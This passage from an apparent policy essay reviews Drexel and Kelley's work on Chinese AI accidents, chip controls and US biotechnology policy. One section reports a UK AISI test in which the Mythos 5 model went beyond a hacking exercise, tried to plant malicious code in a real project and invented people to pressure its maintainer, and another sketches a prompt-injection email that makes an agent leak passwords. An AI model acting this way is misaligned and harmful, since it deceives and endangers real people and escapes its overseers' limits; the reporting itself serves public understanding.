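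A closer comparison is a crash in March 2025, when a Xiaomi electric car hit a barrier on a Chinese motorway seconds after the driver took over from its driver-assistance system, killing three students. Chinese media covered the crash widely, and within three weeks the industry ministry had told carmakers not to advertise such systems as autonomous driving. In August 2026, China announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles (Zhang, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). This looks much like the response that Drexel and Kelley praised in Ohio. But a crash on a public road is harder to hide than a failure inside a laboratory, and no official's career depended on hiding this one.

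### What the incident record can show

Counting AI accidents in each country would be a misleading way to test Drexel and Kelley's claim, as an incident in Britain shows.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

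Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so this was an accident in Drexel and Kelley's sense. It involved an American model in a democratic government's laboratory. AISI partly attributed it to its own choices, including open internet access and some misconfigured tasks, and could not say to what extent the model understood that its targets were real.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and later told the public. Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, in which a configuration error connected models to the internet when they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic reported that it then searched its records for similar cases and found none as serious. These disclosures support what Drexel and Kelley wrote about open societies, because people elsewhere can now avoid the same mistakes.

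But it also means that the public record will contain more American and British incidents than Chinese ones, whichever country is safer. If two incidents from China are published, officials could have hidden two others, or eighteen. A short list from China could therefore result from few accidents or from concealment, and it is not evidence of either.

The British test can't settle the comparison either. AISI did not name the other five models, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out, so we don't know whether any of them were Chinese. They had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with the same tendency would have about a one in eight chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

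A better method is to give Chinese and American models the same tasks under the same conditions, as CAISI did. Censors can't interfere with a test that foreigners run on their own computers. But such tests provide no information about accidents inside Chinese laboratories, which were Drexel and Kelley's main concern.

### A different route for harm

Outsiders can run these tests because the leading Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. Drexel and Kelley imagined a failure that starts in China and spreads abroad while officials cover it up. By 2026, a failure could also start in an American office that had downloaded a Chinese model.

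American companies have adopted Chinese models widely. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. If a company like these built a customer-service agent on a Chinese model that is easy to hijack, a customer could send an email with hidden instructions that make the agent forward other customers' passwords. Disaster amnesia would hardly matter in that case, because Beijing could not hide the failure, and American courts and journalists could pursue the company.

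The developer's work before release would matter a great deal, because Z.ai can repair its own service but cannot recall or repair the copies people have downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. American open models have the same weakness, so the problem comes from open release as much as from the country.

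It is less clear how much damage such models could do. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal overall to an American model released six months earlier. This strengthens Drexel and Kelley's reply to the objection that China lags behind, since six months is not much time to prepare. The gap can be wider on the most dangerous tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the American and British institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 41 software flaws, and it did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of them. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

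### Chip controls and talks with China

The US government tightened the restrictions on chips in October 2023, two months after Drexel spoke in favour of them, but later wavered. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside China have needed a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). There is no sign that Drexel and Kelley's article influenced any of these decisions.

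Chip controls should slow the development of the most capable Chinese systems, but they may not make accidents less likely. Several people told the Asia Society that the controls can make Chinese AI less safe, because they leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. These people have an interest in saying so, and a laboratory that treats safety as a formality might use any extra chips to train a bigger model. Still, a company that is short of chips and afraid of falling behind will probably cut testing before it cuts training.

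Talks are the other way to reduce the danger. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By mid-2026 the two countries were preparing a dialogue on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* identifies an obstacle on both sides: the people who know how to test advanced models often lack political authority, while the people with authority lack the expertise. No single American agency is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release, or negotiating about them with China.

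The same obstacle would affect an agreement to report serious AI accidents, similar to the nuclear agreement governments made after Chernobyl. Each country would need an office that can recognise a dangerous incident and is free to tell a rival about it. CnAISDA has the expertise and the foreign contacts, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the Chinese government.

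## Biotechnology research and the move to a congressional commission

Kelley's longest project at CNAS was on biotechnology. *Reboot* had already announced a follow-up report on the subject. In September 2022, Biden signed an executive order to strengthen American biotechnology, and that November CNAS launched its Task Force on Biotechnology and American Competitiveness.

The task force's job was to recommend policies against threats such as bioterrorism and to help the United States compete in fields from drugs to gene editing. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, chaired it. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs CNAS's technology program, was its executive director. CNAS lists 22 other members from government, universities and industry. Two worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other companies, one for Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, and one for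 Emergent BioSolutions, which sells vaccines to the US government. These industry members know what holds their industry back, but their employers could profit from more federal spending on it.

It is hard to tell how much of the task force was Kelley's work. CNAS's *Biotech Matters* (2024) says she "helps run" it, but according to her later CNAS biography, she launched and ran it. She was a research assistant when it began, so she may have done much of the daily work while more senior people held the titles.

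### Biotech Matters

Kelley published *Biotech Matters* on 20 February 2024 as the first of six commentaries in a series that CNAS (2024) announced the same week. She is the commentary's only author, but much of it summarises four task force sessions, so the conclusions are partly the group's.

In the session on opportunities, members looked beyond medicine and farming. They thought biotechnology could change how factories make textiles, fuel and military materials, and could help clean up polluted land. In the session on obstacles, members found that nobody agrees on how to measure the bioeconomy, meaning economic activity based on biological resources and processes. This is because it cuts across so many industries. Without a measure, officials can't tell whether the country is ahead or whether their policies work. The United States also had no national strategy for biotechnology and too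 few scientists and engineers, while public distrust of science was growing.

At a session on weapons, the group concluded that the country needs a healthy commercial industry to respond quickly to a biological attack. Kelley, who had also defended export controls on chips, suggested that the government consider wider controls on high-risk biotechnologies. At the last session, the group called for a White House strategy, clear measures of progress, better laboratories, more trained people and closer work with allies. Much of this applies *Reboot*'s proposals to a single industry.

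Kelley compares the United States and China on market value and research. In 2021, the United States had about 59 percent of the value of the world's biotechnology sector and China had 11 percent. But an Australian think tank ranked China first in research on biological manufacturing, genetic sequencing, new antibiotics and antivirals, and synthetic biology (the design of new biological systems). Research papers are an early sign of what companies may achieve later, while market value mostly reflects what they have already achieved.

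Kelley concluded that Chinese investment was "chipping away at the difference". Her source was a Bloomberg article, but its headline, "China's $220 Billion Biotech Initiative Is Struggling to Take Off", gives little reason to think China was about to catch up.

Events since then have supported Kelley's view more than that headline. *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) reports that Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the large deals to license new drugs in 2022 and 42 percent in the first quarter of 2025. It was published by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), the congressional body that Kelley later joined. A single quarter may be unusual, and the commission has an interest in raising alarm, but the figures come from the trade press. China also registered more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, compared with about 6,000 in the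 United States.

Money is part of the explanation, and so is faster regulation. Since 2018, Chinese drug trials have been able to start if the regulator does not object within a fixed period. Before then, approval often took more than a year. In *Biotech Matters*, Kelley left open whether American rules allow enough innovation, and China's faster path to trials makes that question more pressing.

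Kelley also complained that AI had "largely eclipsed" biotechnology in Washington. She offered no budget figures or other evidence, though the claim is plausible for the months after Biden's executive order on AI. She didn't see the technologies as rivals in the laboratory, where AI already helps find new drugs, and she wanted the series to examine how the United States could use them together.

### Allies and personal data

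Kelley's other work in 2024 included *Forging a New Era of U.S.-Japan-South Korea Trilateral Cooperation*, a report with Lisa Curtis and Evan Wright. CNAS also lists her comments on a bill that could lead to a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. With Chilukuri and Emily Kilcrease, she responded to an executive order on protecting Americans' sensitive personal data. She also dealt with personal data in other work. In 2022 she had written about Chinese police collecting DNA, and in her next report she recommended better security for American genetic records.

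### Biopower

Chilukuri and Kelley published *Biopower* (CNAS 2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office. It is Kelley's most ambitious published work. *Biopower* defines its title term as "a nation's capacity to harness emerging biotechnologies to enhance national and economic security" and presents the concept as new, but the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the word in the 1970s for the ways in which states manage the bodies and health of their populations. Foucault's meaning is closer to what Chilukuri and Kelley fear from China than to what they want for the United States.

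They think biotechnology is becoming more powerful because scientists can now read, edit and write DNA cheaply. The first nearly complete sequence of the human genome took 13 years and $2.7 billion. A machine can now sequence a human genome in less than a day for under $1,000. Researchers therefore have far more biological data, and AI helps them find patterns in it.

Chilukuri and Kelley accept that the United States can't outcompete China in every sector, so they give five national security arguments for prioritizing biotechnology.

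- Health: a strong industry would help the country detect new diseases and develop vaccines against them. Otherwise, Americans might have to rely on China for a vaccine in the next pandemic, or wait months longer for their own.
- Defence: the armed forces could use armour made of engineered spider silk, runways of "living concrete" whose bacteria fill cracks, and altered *E. coli* bacteria that detect unexploded bombs.
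- The economy: factories could replace imported chemicals with farm waste and wood chips, which the United States has in abundance. Such factories could also bring jobs to rural areas.
- Climate and energy: biofuels and engineered plants could reduce emissions. If all 30 makers of a chemical called BDO, used in plastics, switched to a biological process, they would avoid more than 15 million tons of carbon emissions a year.
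- Norms: the United States should set global rules on privacy, safety and ethics before China does.

The health and defence arguments are good reasons to have some capacity at home. The climate argument is a weaker reason to lead, since a cheap biofuel would reduce emissions whichever country invented it. Together, the five arguments cover medicine, farming, clothing, fuel and weapons, so they are little help to officials choosing between projects. *Reboot* had the same problem. Chilukuri and Kelley narrow the choice a little by asking for more money outside health and medicine, which already receive most of the investment.

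The economic argument relies on a McKinsey estimate that Kelley's two papers report differently. *Biotech Matters* puts the impact of biotechnology at roughly $4 trillion over two decades, or $200 billion a year, while the summary of *Biopower* puts it at $4 trillion a year for the next 20 years. McKinsey's report, *The Bio Revolution* (2020), estimated $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year between 2030 and 2040. The figure in *Biotech Matters* is therefore much too low. The summary of *Biopower* uses the top of McKinsey's range and starts it too early, although the first chapter correctly gives "up to $4 trillion annually between 2030 and 2040". McKinsey was also estimating the benefit to the whole world, and much of that would reach Americans even if other countries led.

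### What Chilukuri and Kelley recommended

Their recommendations cover six areas.

1. Research and infrastructure. The government should spend more on research, especially in defence, energy and manufacturing, and use tax incentives to help companies survive the costly years between a discovery and a product.
2. Talent. Companies should work with schools and offer more apprenticeships, while Congress makes it easier for leading foreign scientists to immigrate.
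3. Biological data. A new American Biobank should pool health and genetic data securely, as the UK Biobank does with the genomes of 500,000 people.
4. Regulation. Agencies should agree on definitions and standards, and a single federal office should be the first point of contact for companies.
5. Global leadership. The United States should declare some kinds of research unacceptable, write standards with its allies and convene an international summit.
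6. Public trust. Senior officials should travel the country to explain the benefits of biotechnology, and Congress should hold regular hearings.

They ask for at least $20 billion in new federal funding. They cite an estimate that China's national and local governments had already invested up to $100 billion in the life sciences.

The new administration soon moved in the opposite direction. By April 2025, it had frozen billions of dollars in biomedical research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025).

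Chilukuri and Kelley model their proposed Biotechnology Safety and Opportunity Summit on the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, which they consider a success. This is a change of emphasis for Kelley, who had complained with Drexel in POLITICO Magazine that the West was discussing rules for AI while China built it. In *Biopower*, she wants the United States to do both. China did take part in the Bletchley summit, but companies have been inconsistent in keeping the promises that followed.

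The 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, is a more encouraging precedent from biology. Scientists there agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They had already voluntarily paused some of these experiments. The people who wrote the rules ran the laboratories that would have to follow them. A summit of governments would also need to involve laboratory heads, including Chinese ones.

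### Chinese research ethics

*Biopower* describes Chinese research ethics more carefully than the 2023 article on AI accidents did. In that article, Drexel and Kelley wrote that China's laws after the He Jiankui scandal left loopholes for similar experiments. Chilukuri and Kelley acknowledge that China "established stronger ethics rules for human studies" and identify the loophole, an exemption for private companies. However, a private clinic that repeated He Jiankui's experiment would probably still be breaking the criminal law of 2021.

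In 2023, the main worry was accidents that Chinese officials would hide. *Biopower* is more concerned with what the state does on purpose. There is good evidence that the authorities collect DNA from Uyghurs, and Chilukuri and Kelley cite reports that scientists in Xinjiang are trying to reconstruct faces from such samples. Their evidence on weapons is weaker. In 2021, the US Department of Commerce restricted trade with several Chinese institutes for helping the military develop "purported" brain-control weapons. Chinese military leaders have also speculated about genetic attacks on particular ethnic groups, but that doesn't show that China has a program to develop such weapons.

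### Is biotechnology a race?

A critic could object that the American and Chinese industries depend on each other too much for "race" to describe their relationship well. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese firms for at least part of their manufacturing. In the first half of 2025, American drug companies signed licensing deals worth about $18.3 billion with Chinese firms. If a Chinese laboratory discovers a cancer drug and an American company licenses it, American patients benefit. Treating the discovery as an American defeat could lead Washington to block the deal.

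Talk of a race can also make it harder to cooperate on safety. Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff at the Pentagon, told NBC DFW that the two countries were unlikely to cooperate on anything, and in some ways least of all on biotechnology and AI. He gave a congressional report as the reason.

Chilukuri and Kelley would probably answer that this dependence is the danger. China exports about 40 percent of the world's active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, and could withhold them in a crisis. They also argue that the biological revolution will happen anyway and that the only question is "which nations will lead it".

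The point about supply justifies making essential medicines at home or in friendly countries, but it doesn't require the United States to lead the whole field. The German company BioNTech developed one of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in partnership with the American company Pfizer. An ally's strength can protect Americans too, as Chilukuri and Kelley's own proposals for joint research imply.

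### The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

Kelley left CNAS to become a policy advisor at the NSCEB, but her biography doesn't give the date. She was still a research associate at CNAS in February 2024. The acknowledgements in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* list her among the people who worked for the commission between March 2023 and April 2025, so she must have moved in the last 14 months of that period. The web page for *Biopower* gives her new title, which would put the move before mid-January 2025, but CNAS may have updated the page later.

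Congress created the commission in the defence act for fiscal year 2022 to review advances in emerging biotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). It belongs to the legislative branch and can only advise. Its 12 members include two senators and two representatives, and its chair is Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The commission lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as a commissioner. His philanthropy Schmidt Futures had supported CNAS's work on export controls, and a program scientist at his Schmidt Sciences sat on the CNAS task force. Such overlaps tend to occur because few people in Washington work on biotechnology and security.

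In its main report, published in April 2025, the commission warned that the United States had three years to act or might never catch up with China, and it asked for at least $15 billion over five years. A third of that would pay for a research program to make biology as predictable to engineer as other materials. The commission also wanted a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, a government-backed investment fund and a network of factories where companies could test large-scale production. It proposed requiring companies that work with national security agencies to stop using certain Chinese suppliers.

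The commission's report is harsher in tone than *Biopower*. Chilukuri and Kelley had called the United States the leading biopower in January, but the commissioners wrote in April that it was already falling behind in key areas. In the commission's account, China steals technology, produces it at scale and then cuts off its rivals' supply. The best evidence for the last step comes from outside biotechnology. In late 2024, China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. For medicine, the commissioners had to rely on an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which Beijing withholds a cancer drug.

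Many of the proposals resemble those in *Biopower*, such as a central office, easier access to biological data and more visas for foreign scientists. The two groups were already drawing on similar ideas while Kelley was at CNAS, as *Biopower* cites the commission's interim report of December 2023. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that she wrote the commission's proposals. BioCentury reported that the commission had finished its main report in 2024, and Kelley may have arrived too late to influence it much. The staff list gives her name without a role.

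The commission's later papers don't settle the matter either. According to NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025*, unnamed staff members wrote them with advice from the commissioners, and the papers are not necessarily official positions.

By 1 August 2026, Congress had enacted 26 provisions reflecting, "in full or in part", 25 of the commission's 49 recommendations (NSCEB 2026). The number of provisions was 21 at the start of the year, according to NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), and had reached 26 by 1 May. The count is generous because a provision that carries out a small part of a recommendation counts as much as one that carries out all of it. The recommendations also vary widely in size, from the largest research program, at $5 billion, to a rule requiring companies to disclose their dependence on single foreign suppliers, which would cost the government nothing.

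Some of the most important proposals had not become law. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would coordinate policy across the government, was still before Congress in May 2026, according to NSCEB (2026). The United States still had no national biotechnology strategy that June, as NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) acknowledged. Kelley had asked for one in *Biotech Matters* more than two years earlier.

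The commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026. Kelley's CNAS biography doesn't mention a later post.
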